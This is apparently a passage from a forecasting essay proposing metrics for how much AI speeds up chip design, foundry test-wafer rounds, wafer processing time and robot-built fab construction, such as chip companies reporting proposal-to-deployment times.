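The most useful measurement would be the time from an AI's proposal for a better chip until large numbers of chips with that improvement are in use. Announcements usually give the date of tape-out or of the first samples, which leaves out the production ramp. In the illustration with g at 2, cutting this time from a year to six months would shorten the doubling time from 10 months to 7. Forethought's 2026 paper suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each round of model training takes, and chip companies could likewise report their own times.

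Forecasters also need to know how much AI contributes in each round. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The same figure from Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would help estimate g for hardware. It should count gains from better design separately from gains due to a new process node. If AI-designed chips were regularly 50% better than their predecessors on the same node, the fast design loop would matter far more than one would expect from Dean's figures.

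For new nodes, the main indicator to track is the number of rounds of test wafers a foundry needs. If AI greatly reduced that number, the slower part of the chip technology loop would also speed up.

Foundries could also report how much of a wafer's production time is processing and how much is waiting. More money can reduce the waiting, so a large share of waiting would support models like GATE, in which money can buy speed. If processing takes up most of the time, forecasts should include a fixed delay that money can't remove.

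If robots cut the human working hours needed to build a fab from 35 million to 5 million while construction still took two years, fabs would be cheaper and companies might build more of them, but each would take just as long to build. Forecasters would therefore also need to know the construction time and how long a robot factory takes to produce as many robots as work in it and its supply chain.
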